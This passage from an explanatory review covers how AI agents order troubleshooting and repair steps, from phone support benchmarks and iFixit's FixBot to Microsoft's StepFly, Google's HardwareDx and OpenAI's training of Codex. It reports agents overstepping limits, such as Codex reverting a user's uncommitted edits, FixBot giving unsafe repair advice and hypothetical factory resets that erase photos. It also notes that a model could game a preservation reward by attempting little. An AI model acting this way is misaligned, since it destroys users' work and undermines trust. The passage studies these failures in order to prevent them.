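| o3-mini | $305 | $635 | $951 | $1,283 |

After training, the model showed little sign of starting with cheap tests and moving on to expensive ones only when necessary, although averages over many patients could hide a clearer order within each case. If it had learned to do this, its spending per turn should have climbed, but the later turns added $285, $274 and $287, hardly more than the first. Before training they had added $279, $291 and $220, so the only clear saving was on the first turn, where spending fell by a quarter. The average cost per case still rose, because the trained model took 4.1 turns per case instead of 3.0.

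Both studies measure cost in dollars, so neither result shows that a model would learn to spare patients an invasive test. The same kind of training could penalize harm, but someone would have to supply the risks of each test for each patient. Alternatively, a calculation outside the model could choose the next test. *Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (2025) takes this approach, using a language model within a statistical method for designing experiments.

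## Phone support: solving for the order of checks

A support assistant can also use a calculation made outside the model to choose the next question in a call. Phone companies hear the same complaints every day, so they can measure how often each fault occurs and how long it takes to check for it.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark for customer-service agents, developed at Sierra, which makes such agents. In its telecom part, a customer has no service, has no mobile data or can't send picture messages. The cause is one or more hidden faults, such as airplane mode left on, a loose SIM card or a used-up data allowance. A second language model plays the customer and operates a simulated phone.

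The agent can look up the account and change things on the company's side, such as turning on roaming, but it can't touch the phone, so it can only advise the customer on what to do there. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that this design reflects real technical support, where the customer has to do part of the work.

The assistant gets two documents. A policy sets the rules, such as agreeing on a price before adding data to the customer's plan. A troubleshooting guide lists 14 things the customer can check and 14 she can change, and explains which setting to suspect for each problem. The guide covers service first, then mobile data, then picture messages, because each depends on the one before.

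Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, and Barres and colleagues tested models on a balanced set of 114. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 34 per cent. It did 18 percentage points better when it could operate the phone itself, so much of the difficulty lay in guiding another person. Models have since improved so much that AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a Stanford database, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

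The telecom score depends only on whether the phone works at the end, so needless or badly ordered steps cost the agent nothing.

### Counting faults and pricing questions

Vatsa and Eiers (2026) noticed in *Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* that an agent words its messages differently in every call but keeps facing the same decisions. Their program reduces a conversation to four facts: the kind of problem, whether it is fixed yet, whether anything prevents a fix, and which check comes next. In 1,721 practice conversations, agents wrote 18,254 different messages, but only 69 combinations of these facts occurred.

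Vatsa and Eiers count the repair as part of a check. The agent asks the customer to look at one setting and change it if it's wrong.

In an invented example of the method, a customer can't send picture messages and only three things can be wrong. The probabilities come from eight past cases, and the effort of a check is measured by the number of turns it takes the customer.

| Check | Past cases with the fault | Turns | Probability per turn |
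|---|---|---|---|
| Is the customer abroad with roaming off? | 6 of 8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Is airplane mode on? | 4 of 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Is the phone limited to 2G, an old and slow network? | 4 of 8 | 2 | 0.25 |

The last column is the probability-to-cost ratio from Microsoft's troubleshooter, and the agent asks its questions in order of that ratio. The rule is exact only when there is a single fault, and these customers can have several, so Vatsa and Eiers compared all six possible orders. With the agent's order, the four customers with the 2G fault need all three checks, which take 4 turns each. The three customers with only the roaming fault need 1 turn each, and the remaining customer needs 2. The total is 21 turns, compared with 22 to 30 for the other orders. Leaving the travel question until last is worst.

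The full version has 14 checks. For picture messages, Vatsa and Eiers counted faults in 1,013 training tasks and measured turns in conversations that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had already completed. They kept the guide's three stages, which act as precedence constraints. The roaming check has the highest fault probability per turn, at 0.61, but comes third because the airplane mode and SIM card checks belong to an earlier stage. The SIM check comes second even though its own is only 0.18, the lowest of any check that ever finds a fault.

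When Opus chose the order itself, it usually asked about travel only after seven other checks. Two of those were for a private network connection and a data-saving mode, neither of which had caused the problem in any training task.

A small program, the controller, then runs the checks in the solved order. If the next move is clear, it sends a standard message or changes the account without calling the language model. If the customer says something unexpected, such as asking where to find a setting, the model writes the reply. The controller also stops the model from passing the customer to a human while useful checks remain, though it allows the transfer after three attempts.

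### Results on new tasks

Vatsa and Eiers froze the code for the third version of their controller, then drew 114 picture-messaging tasks at random to test it on. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small model that anyone can download.

| Agent | Tasks solved, of 114 | Model calls per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 33 | 20.9 |
| Qwen trained on Opus's conversations | 100 | 17.6 |
| Qwen with the controller | 109 | 1.5 |
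| Opus alone | 110 | 16.9 |
| Opus with the controller | 112 | 0.25 |

The controller raised Qwen's success rate from 29 to 96 per cent, about the same as Opus alone, and removed 93 per cent of its model calls. With Opus, it made little difference to the number of tasks solved but cut the cost of a conversation from $0.49 to about one cent.

Vatsa and Eiers also trained Qwen to imitate Opus, using 207 of Opus's successful conversations. This raised the number of tasks Qwen solved from 33 to 100, nine fewer than with the controller. The trained model saved few calls because it still had to make every decision itself. But the gain is large for four and a half hours of training on one processor, and it suggests that a model can learn much of a troubleshooting routine from examples.

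Writing the order into the prompt also helped. On an earlier set of 114 tasks, Qwen alone solved 31. It solved 69 with a checklist of the solved order, and 103 with the checklist and time to reason, one more than the controller solved then. But Qwen needed about 20 model calls per conversation with the checklist, compared with about five with the controller.

The simulated customers may be easier to understand than real ones, and each version of the controller fixed mistakes that the previous one had made on similar tasks. However, the controller could handle faults that were missing from its training data. On 60 such tasks, attempted three times each, Qwen solved 40 per cent on all three attempts by itself and 93 per cent with the controller. The check for a new fault came from the guide, so it was still on the list, but in last place.

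### Why the order hardly mattered

Vatsa and Eiers also ran the controller with other orders on the earlier set of 114 tasks. Qwen completed 102 tasks with the solved order, 103 with the guide's own order and 97 with a random one. Success depended on making every relevant check, and the order made little difference.

Qwen's failures fit this explanation. Without the controller, it failed 81 times on the newest tasks, and in 73 of those it passed the customer to a human when the controller would still have had checks to try. With the controller, it solved 69 of the 73. In one conversation it found two of three faults, never asked whether the customer was travelling, and told her it had run out of standard steps.

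A bad order does so little harm because almost every step is quick and reversible. If the customer turns off Wi-Fi calling and the messages still don't go through, she can turn it back on. No check prevents another, so an agent that keeps going will eventually reach the right one. The worst order in the three-fault example wastes nine turns across eight customers, but all eight still get a working phone.

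Even the saving in turns is doubtful in practice. Opus's conversations averaged 31.5 customer messages with the controller and 28.2 without it, because the controller requests only one check at a time.

### Estimating probabilities and choosing a step

Vatsa and Eiers suspected that models can estimate roughly how likely each fault is but use those estimates badly. The telecom tasks can't show whether this is true, so the researchers tested it on a simulated coding job in which each move takes some minutes of work and the true probabilities are known.

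Opus read a one-page description and estimated the probability of each move's possible results. A solver, a standard algorithm for finding the plan with the lowest expected time, used those estimates to choose the moves. The expected time was 29.94 minutes per task, the same as when the solver used the true probabilities. When Opus chose the moves itself, the expected time was 32.96 minutes. An older model, Claude Opus 5, reasoned about each move first and still took 32.21 minutes.

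Decisions based on the model's estimates were therefore 7 to 9 per cent better than the model's own choices. For troubleshooting, this suggests asking a model how likely each fault is and using a formula to order the checks. But the experiment covered only 46 possible situations, and a Claude model had written the simulated job, including its true probabilities, so another Claude model may have found them unusually easy to guess.

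Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, asked a model how confident it was that it could correctly answer questions about obscure facts. Its stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by an average of 62 percentage points. After they corrected the figures using questions with known answers, the gap fell to 3 points. An assistant's confidence in its guesses about a phone might need the same correction, which a phone company could make using its repair records.

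Ding and colleagues also tried giving the model the corrected probabilities while still letting it choose the step. In a simple game, a prize is in one of several boxes, and the model can guess which one or first give up part of the prize to look inside a box. If there are two boxes and looking reduces the prize by a tenth, the model should guess without looking only when it is more than 90 per cent sure. Even a small model could play such games well once it had the probabilities. In more realistic tasks, including the probabilities in the prompt produced better decisions than reinforcement learning without them.

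The estimates need to be more accurate when the decision is close. Vatsa and Eiers illustrate this with failed software tests at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. A test may fail because a programmer's latest change broke something or because of a random glitch. Ignoring a real fault loses two hours of a developer's time, removing a harmless change loses one hour, and asking a person to investigate always takes a quarter of an hour.

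Let b be the probability that the change is at fault. Ignoring the failure loses an expected 2b hours, which is better than asking a person when b is below 0.125. Removing the change loses an expected 1 − b hours, which makes it the best choice when b is above 0.75. Estimating b as 0.3 when it is really 0.5 does no harm, because asking a person is still best, but estimating it as 0.8 when it is really 0.7 leads to removing the change when a person should have looked first. The controller made this second mistake at first. Only 72 per cent of the changes it rated most likely to be at fault actually were.

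The Mozilla tests also include a case where leaving the choice to a solver did not save money. On the 169 failures with complete records, the corrected controller cost $14.16 per failure. Qwen, given the same prices and probabilities, cost $13.23, as did a fixed rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person. The gap between the controller and the fixed rule was small enough to be chance. In a separate sample, where both models were shown prices, Qwen started with a harmless check, rerunning the test, in 612 of 631 cases, and Opus did the same in 541.

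Other studies disagree about how well models follow instructions on how to weigh different outcomes. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, asked models to make medical diagnoses and inferred from their choices how heavily each one weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. All the models, including GPT-5, had trouble adopting a different weighting when the prompt specified one. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), however, found that capable models in emergency triage generally shifted their decisions as instructed if they could reason first.

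A model's stated probability may not fully explain its choice either. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), stated probabilities often failed to capture everything that influenced a model's medical decisions, though the gap was small in the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also warns that a model's action may not follow from its stated probability and instructions. A developer who wants an assistant to avoid erasing phones would therefore be safer giving a solver a penalty for data loss than relying on an instruction in the prompt.

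### Adding a destructive step

The telecom benchmark can test whether an agent is thorough, follows a policy and can guide a nervous customer, but it has almost no destructive steps, so it can't test whether the agent would avoid them. The customer can switch settings on and off, reseat the SIM card and restart the phone, but there is no factory reset. Restoring the default network settings could erase ones she had entered herself, though she could write them down first. Extra data costs money, but the agent has to agree on the price with her beforehand.

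Barres and colleagues made one simulated customer a retired librarian who fears losing precious photos when someone suggests a restart. No step in the guide can erase photos, so the agent only has to reassure the customer. The fear would be reasonable if the guide included a factory reset.

Suppose someone added a phone reset, which takes one turn, to the three-fault example. It would correct airplane mode and the 2G setting, but not roaming, which the company controls. If the solver counts only turns, the best fixed order is to ask about travel and then reset the phone. Three customers need 1 turn and the other five need 2, for a total of 13 turns instead of 21, but those five would lose everything on their phones.

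Vatsa and Eiers's method can already account for the loss a reset may cause, because it assigns each move a weight in a unit chosen by whoever deploys the agent. If each reset has an expected loss of L turns, the total for the plan with the reset is 13 + 5L turns, which is more than 21 once L exceeds 1.6. Placing almost any value on the photographs would therefore remove the reset from this plan. A developer who prefers strict ordering can instead keep the reset off the list of permitted moves until the customer confirms she has a backup.

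Either way, the controller has to keep track of whether a backup exists. Its four facts don't include this, so it would treat a customer with a full backup the same as one with none. Vatsa and Eiers show that grouping different cases together does little harm as long as each move has nearly the same cost in all of them, but the cost of a reset clearly depends on whether the customer has a backup.

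The size of the loss from a reset is harder to estimate from records than the frequency of a fault. Conversations in which nobody reset a phone contain no information about what a reset destroys. Even 300 resets without a reported loss would show only, with 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than about one reset in 100 causes a loss. If a lost photo collection counts as a loss of 3,000 turns, the expected loss could still be as high as 30 turns per reset.

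The scoring would also need to change. The benchmark could check at the end that the photographs still exist, just as it now checks that the phone has a signal. This would catch an agent that erased them. But if an agent recommended a reset without asking about a backup and the photographs happened to survive, the evaluator would have to read the conversation to catch the mistake.

The controller's persistence, which accounts for most of its success, would then become a danger. It works through the list and passes the customer to a human only when the written policy requires it. If the list ended with a reset, the controller would tell her to erase her phone before letting her speak to anyone. A higher penalty on the reset would prevent this only if the controller could choose a human instead, so that choice needs a penalty too, like the service call in Microsoft's troubleshooter. Suppose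 passing her to a human counts as 20 turns and a one-turn reset has an even chance of working. Trying the reset first then has an expected total of 1 + L + 10 turns, where L is the expected loss from the reset, measured in turns. The reset is worth trying only if L is below 9.

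## Repair advice that follows a written order: consumer devices, cloud incidents and datacentre machines

The phone-support controller's developers could calculate an order of steps because they had more than a thousand past cases. Someone with a dead thirty-year-old television has no such record, and nobody is likely to compile one. But an experienced person has often written down an order in a repair guide, a service manual or an escalation ladder. An assistant that follows it doesn't have to estimate probabilities or losses, because the writer has already weighed them, at least roughly.

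### FixBot and the repair library

FixBot is a repair assistant built on such documents. iFixit, which publishes free repair guides and sells parts and tools, launched it in December 2025. Before each answer, FixBot searches the company's 125,000 guides, its question-and-answer forum and a large collection of manuals. In *Feedback*, a thread on its forum, iFixit explains that it gave existing language models tools for searching its library rather than training a new model.

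The user describes the problem to FixBot in words or with a photo. FixBot identifies the exact model, asks follow-up questions to rule out causes, and then finds the part and the guide. iFixit's example is an iPad with cracked glass. On an iPad 2, the glass and the display are separate, so the owner can replace the glass alone for $25. On newer iPads they are fused, so she has to replace both. Looking up the model is free and stops her from ordering the wrong part.

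iFixit promises that FixBot explains the risks before an anxious user commits to a repair. That helps her decide whether to go ahead, but it doesn't ensure that safer steps come first. In the demonstration on iFixit's *Meet FixBot, Your AI Repair Helper*, a user reports that her iPhone 15 is slow and sometimes shuts off. After a single search, FixBot replies "You need a new battery" and starts looking for the part. iFixit may have shortened the exchange for this advertisement, but the user could have checked the battery's condition in the phone's settings in a few seconds.

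In *I couldn’t fix it with iFixit’s AI FixBot*, an article for the technology site The Verge, Hollister tried the assistant on three repair jobs. His Sony tube television came on only when he nudged the power cord, which turned out to be broken. FixBot began sensibly by asking for the model number and whether the power light was off or blinking. It then told him to discharge a high-voltage terminal before opening the case, which is impossible because the terminal is inside.

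iFixit uploaded the television's factory service manual, and Hollister tried again. This time FixBot gave the safer advice to leave the set unplugged for a while first. But it also recommended taking out the main circuit board and remelting the solder joints of the power circuitry, which isn't on that board. It didn't ask about the cord until Hollister mentioned it, and even then it still recommended the soldering.

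Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, told Hollister that the company's troubleshooting procedures start with the power cable. He suggested that the factory manual was for skilled technicians who would already have ruled out something as simple as a broken cord. An assistant can therefore follow a manual from the first page and still skip the simplest check. It has to work out what the intended reader would have done before opening the manual, and whether the user has done it.

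FixBot also did not follow a written warning in iFixit's *General Safety Warnings (All Devices)*, which advises readers to leave repairs of tube displays to an experienced technician. Following that advice would have ended the job before any soldering. With Hollister's heat pump, FixBot made the opposite mistake and told him to call a technician without asking whether he had cleaned the filters. Cleaning them had apparently already restored the heat. Three jobs in FixBot's launch week can't show how often it gets the order wrong, and iFixit may have improved it since. iFixit says it tests FixBot on thousands of real repair questions, but its announcement gives no scores.

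Usage limits also affect how many checks an assistant can suggest. According to iFixit's *FixBot Pro* (2026), free users could send 14 messages a day as of July 2026, and at most seven in half an hour. In the phone-support tests, customers sent about 28 messages per conversation when Claude Opus 5.5 worked alone. At that rate, a free user would need two days' allowance for one fault. Suggesting several harmless checks in one message would help, and the user could safely try them in any order.

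### Scoring repair advice

*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tests repair advice on real questions from Reddit, with 350 about data recovery, 335 about phones and 306 about computers. Three technicians, each with more than ten years' experience, wrote reference solutions. Three more checked the solutions and revised 31 of them.

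Six models answered every question in English and in Bangla. A language model scored each answer on five-point scales for correctness, completeness and practicality, and marked it safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but all six models made substantial errors, including about which repair to try first. Phone repair was the hardest and riskiest field, and answers were generally worse in Bangla than in English.

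The models often made an ordering error, recommending unsafe recovery steps before the owner had secured the data. This matters a great deal for the 96 data-recovery questions about hard drives with physical or mechanical faults.

Even so, none of the four scores measures the order of steps or whether the owner can undo them. The safety score may reflect a dangerous order, but it doesn't distinguish a step nobody should take from the right steps in the wrong order, two problems that a developer would fix differently. Each model also has to reply at once, with no clarifying questions, so it can't check whether a backup exists. At best, it can tell the owner to copy the drive first if she has no backup.

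*Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps* (2025) does score models on the order of steps, but for recipes. The model has to restore the original sequence of a recipe whose steps have been shuffled. The paper tests how performance changes as recipes get longer and the shuffling more thorough, and reports that models still have weaknesses.

Putting recipe steps in order is a poor test of troubleshooting because a recipe's order depends mostly on which steps are possible at each point. A cook can't stir flour into a batter before the batter exists, but a phone's owner can do a factory reset at any time. A model could therefore order every recipe correctly and still recommend the reset first. Neither evaluation measures whether reversible steps come before destructive ones.

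Researchers could add such a score to the Reddit questions, but counting misplaced steps wouldn't be enough. Suppose the right order for a failing external drive is to try another cable, copy the drive, run a repair tool that writes to it, and finally reformat it. If one answer puts the copy before the cable and another puts the repair tool before the copy, each has one of the six pairs of steps in the wrong order. Both get the same score, but only the second is likely to lose data. It would be better to have technicians mark the pairs where the order matters, as engineers do with precedence constraints, and count only mistakes in those.

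### StepFly: keeping an agent to the guide

An assistant can leave out a step even when it has the right guide. Hollister's third job was opening a Nintendo 64 games console. iFixit's guide has the reader remove the two front feet before turning the console over. FixBot left out this step, and the feet fell on the floor.

A skipped step can do much more harm in a large online service. Microsoft's engineers write troubleshooting guides for recurring incidents, with instructions for each step and what to do next depending on the result. Mao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepFly*, studied 92 of these guides from nine teams and built a system that makes language-model agents follow them.

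One guide deals with a service that has become less available. The engineer finds the most frequent error in the logs and compares it with a list of known problems. If it isn't there, she looks for a recent software release that could have caused it. If she finds one, the guide recommends undoing the release. Otherwise she checks whether a service hers depends on failed at the same time. If one did, she transfers the incident to the team responsible for that service, and if not, she asks a colleague to investigate further. Undoing the release is the only repair step, and it comes after the checks that identify the release as a possible cause.

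Two people independently examined every guide line by line for problems. Unclear or imprecise instructions made up 37.4 per cent of the problems, and faulty database instructions another 27.2 per cent. Only 5.1 per cent concerned the flow from one step to the next. The engineers had mostly written down the order of the steps, but had often failed to explain how to carry out a step or judge its result. Vague criteria can also disrupt the order, because an agent that can't determine whether an error rate counts as "high" can't choose which branch to take.

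StepFly prepares each guide before an incident. A language model turns the guide into a graph, with a node for each step and arrows for the permitted moves between steps. Some arrows have conditions, such as "no recent release". The guide's author then reviews the graph. On 15 guides, the model found almost every step. About 9 per cent of the arrows it drew were wrong, and it missed about 4 per cent of the correct ones.

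During an incident, a scheduler program controls which steps can start. Every arrow between steps is "unknown" at first. When a step finishes, its outgoing arrows become "enabled" or "disabled", depending on the result. A step can start only when none of the arrows leading to it are unknown and at least one is enabled. The scheduler then gives an agent that one step. The agent can read the whole guide and the results so far, but it can't move to another step by itself. If a step still fails after several attempts, the scheduler disables all the arrows leaving it.

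Mao and colleagues tested the system on 80 past incidents covered by the 15 guides. They compared it with ReAct, a standard design in which one agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and with TaskWeaver, in which one agent plans and another writes code. A run counted as a success only if the agent took the right path through the guide and reached the right conclusion. The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded.

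| Method | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71.3 | 61.3 | 66.9 | 72.5 |
| TaskWeaver | 80.0 | 68.1 | 72.5 | 80.6 |
| StepFly without prepared queries | 91.9 | 73.8 | 81.9 | 85.6 |
| StepFly | 94.4 | 84.4 | 92.5 | 88.8 |

The full system has ready-made database queries that the other two designs lack, so the third row, which leaves them out, is a fairer measure of what the scheduler adds. There, StepFly still beat TaskWeaver by 5 to 12 percentage points and ReAct by 12 to 21. Some of that gain may come from StepFly's separate memory for large results, which ReAct doesn't have. But the scheduler seems to matter too, since ReAct often stopped partway through and TaskWeaver's main problem was carrying out the wrong steps.

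These models are now old, and a newer one might need less help to follow the steps. The guides were also unusually good because experienced engineers had revised all 15 before the test. An agent using the original versions would probably do worse.

Unlike the phone-support benchmark, this test penalises an agent for taking the wrong route to the right answer. But it compares the route only with the guide, so an agent that follows a badly ordered guide still gets full marks.

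The availability guide may be an example. In about 73 per cent of the incidents it covered, the cause was the other service, which the engineer checks last. If the earlier checks accounted for all the rest, ordering the checks by Microsoft's probability-to-cost ratio would put the last one first, unless it took about 2.7 times as long as the others combined. The guide's author may have had a reason for the order, such as ruling out the team's own mistakes before passing the incident to someone else. Still, an engineer who follows the guide step by step usually does several checks before the one that finds the cause.

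StepFly avoids this by running independent checks at the same time. Engineers changed a few sentences in seven suitable guides to show which steps were independent. Running up to five steps at once then cut the average time by about half. This works because the checks only read data, whereas two agents attempting repairs at the same time could interfere with each other.

StepFly's agents mostly query logs and compare measurements rather than make repairs, and an engineer reviews their conclusion before taking any action. More than 70 teams at Microsoft use a prototype, which has cut the median time to deal with an incident by about 34 per cent. The results show that a scheduler can keep an agent to a written order of checks, but they don't cover agents that must decide whether to restart a server or delete a corrupted database.

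### HardwareDx: one ladder for each part

Technicians in Google's datacentres take machines apart. A machine used for AI has more than 100 replaceable parts, and when one fails, thousands of processors in other machines may have to wait. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a trained model diagnoses the fault and a fixed escalation ladder sets the order of repairs.

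The model is a graph neural network, which represents the machine as a network of connected parts and passes information along the connections. It uses this layout, along with test results, sensor readings and error messages, to estimate the probability that each part is faulty. For example, if two graphics processors are no longer detected and they share a connection to the rest of the machine, that connection is probably at fault. If they have separate connections, the fault is more likely to be in the processors themselves or the board that holds them.

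The system treats any part with a fault probability above 0.5 as faulty and looks up the repair ladder for that type of part. For a central processor, a technician first reseats it, taking it out and putting it back. If the machine fails its tests again, she replaces the processor, and if it still fails, the motherboard. The system records what technicians have tried so that it can move up the ladder instead of repeating a step. After a set number of rounds, an expert takes over.

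Google randomly assigned machines in service to either HardwareDx or its previous system. The average repair time was shorter with HardwareDx, by 18.3 per cent on machines with Nvidia's H100 processors and by 16.1 per cent on machines with Google's own processors, called TPUs. The H100 figure comes from only 225 repairs, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 33 per cent. The TPU figure comes from 2,567 repairs, which narrows the plausible range to roughly 11 to 21 per cent.

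HardwareDx mainly improved the choice of part to repair, so the saving doesn't show that the ladder is in the best order. The old system also looked up a fixed sequence of repairs, after scoring possible faults with many hundreds of handwritten rules. When a machine had both memory errors and a slow data connection, those rules called for repairs to both. The new model learned that faulty memory was slowing the connection, so technicians could start with the memory and leave the connection alone.

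Reseating a part first can be slower than swapping it immediately, because the tests after each step take many hours. Suppose reseating takes half an hour and works 40 per cent of the time, swapping takes an hour and always works, and the tests take six hours. Reseating first, then swapping if that fails, takes 6.5 + 0.6 × 7 = 10.7 hours on average, while swapping immediately takes 7. To save time, reseating would have to work at least 93 per cent of the time. But it also avoids using a new part in 40 per cent of cases, while adding an average of 3.7 hours. Reseating first is therefore worthwhile if the part is worth more than about nine hours of the machine's time, which may be true of an expensive processor but not of a cable.

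Wen and colleagues also tried a version without a ladder, in which the model chooses the action itself. For each part, it first estimates whether the machine would pass its next test if nobody touched the part. If that seems unlikely, it picks the action most likely to succeed from those that technicians have often taken in similar situations. It doesn't account for an action's cost, so it would choose a swap over a reseat even if the swap were only slightly more likely to work. Limiting the choice to familiar actions offers some protection, because the system won't start by replacing the motherboard if technicians almost never do. The system therefore partly inherits the technicians' order, even though nobody wrote it down.

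On 941 past repairs, this version proposed all the actions that finally fixed the machine in 63 per cent of cases, compared with 56 per cent for the old system. But technicians sometimes reseat several parts at once. Records of these repairs make poorer training data because they don't show which part was at fault, so the model treats each one as equally responsible for the fix.

### EvalRx: a ladder for repairing AI models

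AI models can themselves need repair, for example when they keep misreading charts. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *EvalRx*, describe an agent that looks for the cause of such mistakes and then tries to correct them. Its ladder has four rungs, in order of cost and invasiveness:

1. rewriting the instructions the model receives;
2. adding tools or extra steps around the model;
3. reading or adjusting its internal calculations while it runs;
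4. changing its stored parameters through further training, which requires a person's approval.

The agent starts on the lowest rung that could address the cause and moves up only if the repairs there don't work. It accepts a repair only if the repaired model does better than the unchanged one on new cases and its other abilities don't suffer too much. One small model's accuracy on questions about charts rose from 49.2 to 79.7 per cent after a repair on the second rung. The repair corrected 45 answers but made six correct ones wrong, so even a mild repair can do damage that only a comparison with the original model would reveal.

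Liu and colleagues always keep the original model, and further training produces a new copy instead of overwriting it. Further training is the last and most invasive step, but it can be undone by going back to the original, much as a phone can be restored from a backup.

Accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 percentage points across 12 combinations of model family and type of input. Liu and colleagues didn't compare their ladder with a search that started higher up, so the gain doesn't show whether the order helped. The case for starting low is that changing an instruction is quick and easy to undo.

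### When the written order doesn't fit

A ladder suits Google's datacentres because the company owns many machines of the same design and knows what technicians have done to each. The experts who wrote the ladder could account for the risk of damage once for all the machines. FixBot's users have thousands of different devices, and iFixit acknowledges that it doesn't have a guide for every one. For an obscure model, FixBot relies on manufacturers' documents, web searches and information about similar devices. If it borrows the order of steps from a similar device, a step that was safe on that device can damage the user's. For example, an owner who followed the iPad 2's instructions on a newer iPad would try to pry the glass off a display that is fused to it.

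New datacentre machines have the same problem at first. When machines with Nvidia's H200 processors became generally available, Google's handwritten rules gave the right diagnosis in 59.6 per cent of test cases. HardwareDx, which had already learned from the older H100 machines, was right in 72.2 per cent, and in 94.2 per cent four months later. A model can therefore apply some of what it learned from older machines to a new one before anyone has updated the rules. These results only measure how well it identifies the faulty part, so they don't show whether it could also work out a safe order of repairs for a part that has no ladder yet.

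Written orders also go out of date. In Microsoft's guides, the most common fault in the database instructions was a fixed value, such as a time range, that the engineer should have replaced for each incident. An outdated label that marks a step as safe can be more dangerous than an outdated query, which usually just fails or returns the wrong data. For example, a guide that listed restarting an iPhone as harmless to evidence was correct until iOS 26 and then wrong for some months.

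Someone writing a phone repair guide can't know a particular owner's situation, such as whether they have a backup, but can tell the assistant to ask. In a system like StepFly, that question would be a separate step, and the assistant could proceed to the factory reset only if the owner answered "yes".

How the author arranges the arrows matters because StepFly starts a step when all its incoming arrows are settled and *at least one* is enabled. Suppose one arrow leads to the reset from "milder steps have failed" and another from "the owner has a backup". If the milder steps have failed and the owner has no backup, the scheduler will still let the reset begin. The author has to put the conditions in sequence, so that failure of the milder steps leads to the question about the backup, and only a confirmed backup leads to the reset.

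The same rule makes the occasional wrong arrow more serious. If the language model mistakenly draws an arrow from an early battery check to the reset, a "no" to the backup question will no longer prevent the reset. A quick review of the graph may be enough for a guide that contains only checks, since an extra arrow between two log searches wastes a few seconds. If the guide includes a reset, the author should trace every arrow that leads to it.

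## OpenAI's coding models: training against destructive actions

Whoever writes a StepFly guide has to know which steps are destructive and put the right conditions before them. Researchers have also tried to train agents to recognise and avoid such steps, so that nobody has to list them in advance.

### Learning which actions have no way back

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to detect irreversible actions without anyone having to label them. It relies on the fact that some events, such as a glass breaking, happen in only one order. The researchers recorded an agent's experience in a simple game, picked pairs of moments from the recordings, and trained a neural network to predict which moment in each pair came first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the agent probably did something in between that it can't undo. If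 the two situations come in either order about equally often, its prediction will be close to 50/50, and the agent can probably get from each one to the other.

The researchers then either penalised the agent for actions that the network rated as irreversible, which resembles priced ordering, or blocked those actions, which is closer to strict ordering. Agents learned to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart without any reward for doing so, because a fallen pole stays down. In another game they kept to a stone path instead of trampling grass that wouldn't recover. In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck. An agent learned this game better with the penalty than without it.

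The method estimates whether an action can be reversed, but not whether anyone would want to reverse it. Repaired phones come after broken ones in nearly every recording, so a successful repair would look as irreversible as losing a photo collection. The estimate also depends on the recordings. If nobody in them restored a phone from a backup, the network would rate a factory reset as irreversible even for an owner who had a backup.

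In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to simulated robots. The robots learned to detect when they couldn't recover on their own, such as after pushing an object off a table, and to ask a person for help only then.

A coding agent can type any command, so it has far more possible actions than a robot in a small simulated world. OpenAI took a narrower approach with its coding models, training them to avoid one kind of loss that they tended to cause.

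### A simulated user who edits the same files

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, changes files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Much of this work is troubleshooting, and the closest equivalent to a factory reset is restoring files to an earlier version. Programmers usually keep earlier versions with Git, a program that can restore anything they have *committed*, or saved to the project's history. Uncommitted changes exist only in the working folder, so restoring an earlier version over them destroys them.

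OpenAI first described training its coding models to avoid destructive actions in the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety tests. A simple request such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead an agent to run commands that delete work. OpenAI had observed that its coding models were more likely to attempt such commands when they came across edits the user had made during the task.

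Suppose a programmer asks Codex to fix how an invoice program displays dates. While Codex works, she corrects the tax rate in the same file. The date fix fails its test, and Codex restores the last committed version of the file to start over. This removes both the failed fix and her new tax rate, and she may not notice until a customer complains.

To train against this, OpenAI had a second model play the user during reinforcement learning. While the coding model worked on a task, the simulated user made edits that conflicted with its work. The coding model received a reward if it did not revert these edits during the attempt.

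This reward depends only on whether the user's edits survive, so the model can earn it by working around them, asking the user what she wants, or giving up. OpenAI doesn't say how large this reward is compared with the reward for finishing the task. If it is too large, the model does best by attempting very little, and if it is too small, the model gains by overwriting any edit that gets in its way.

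### Rising scores under changing conditions

OpenAI also built an evaluation of how well a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. GPT-5-Codex scored 0.66, GPT-5.1-Codex 0.70 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 0.75. A month later, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.76 after the same kind of training, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025).

OpenAI uses these scores to judge whether the training worked, but successive models differ in many other ways. OpenAI would have to train the same model with and without the simulated user to isolate its effect.

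The score for the next model, GPT-5.3-Codex, is even harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company kept the training but also added instructions to Codex's command-line program, so that the model would clear up conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The score rose by 12 points, to 0.88, and some or all of that rise could have come from the added instructions.

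OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's changes in the same folder. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this, again with simulated user work.

| Model | Avoided destructive actions (original test) | Preserved the user's work (undo test) | Undid its own changes perfectly (undo test) |
|---|---|---|---|
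| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
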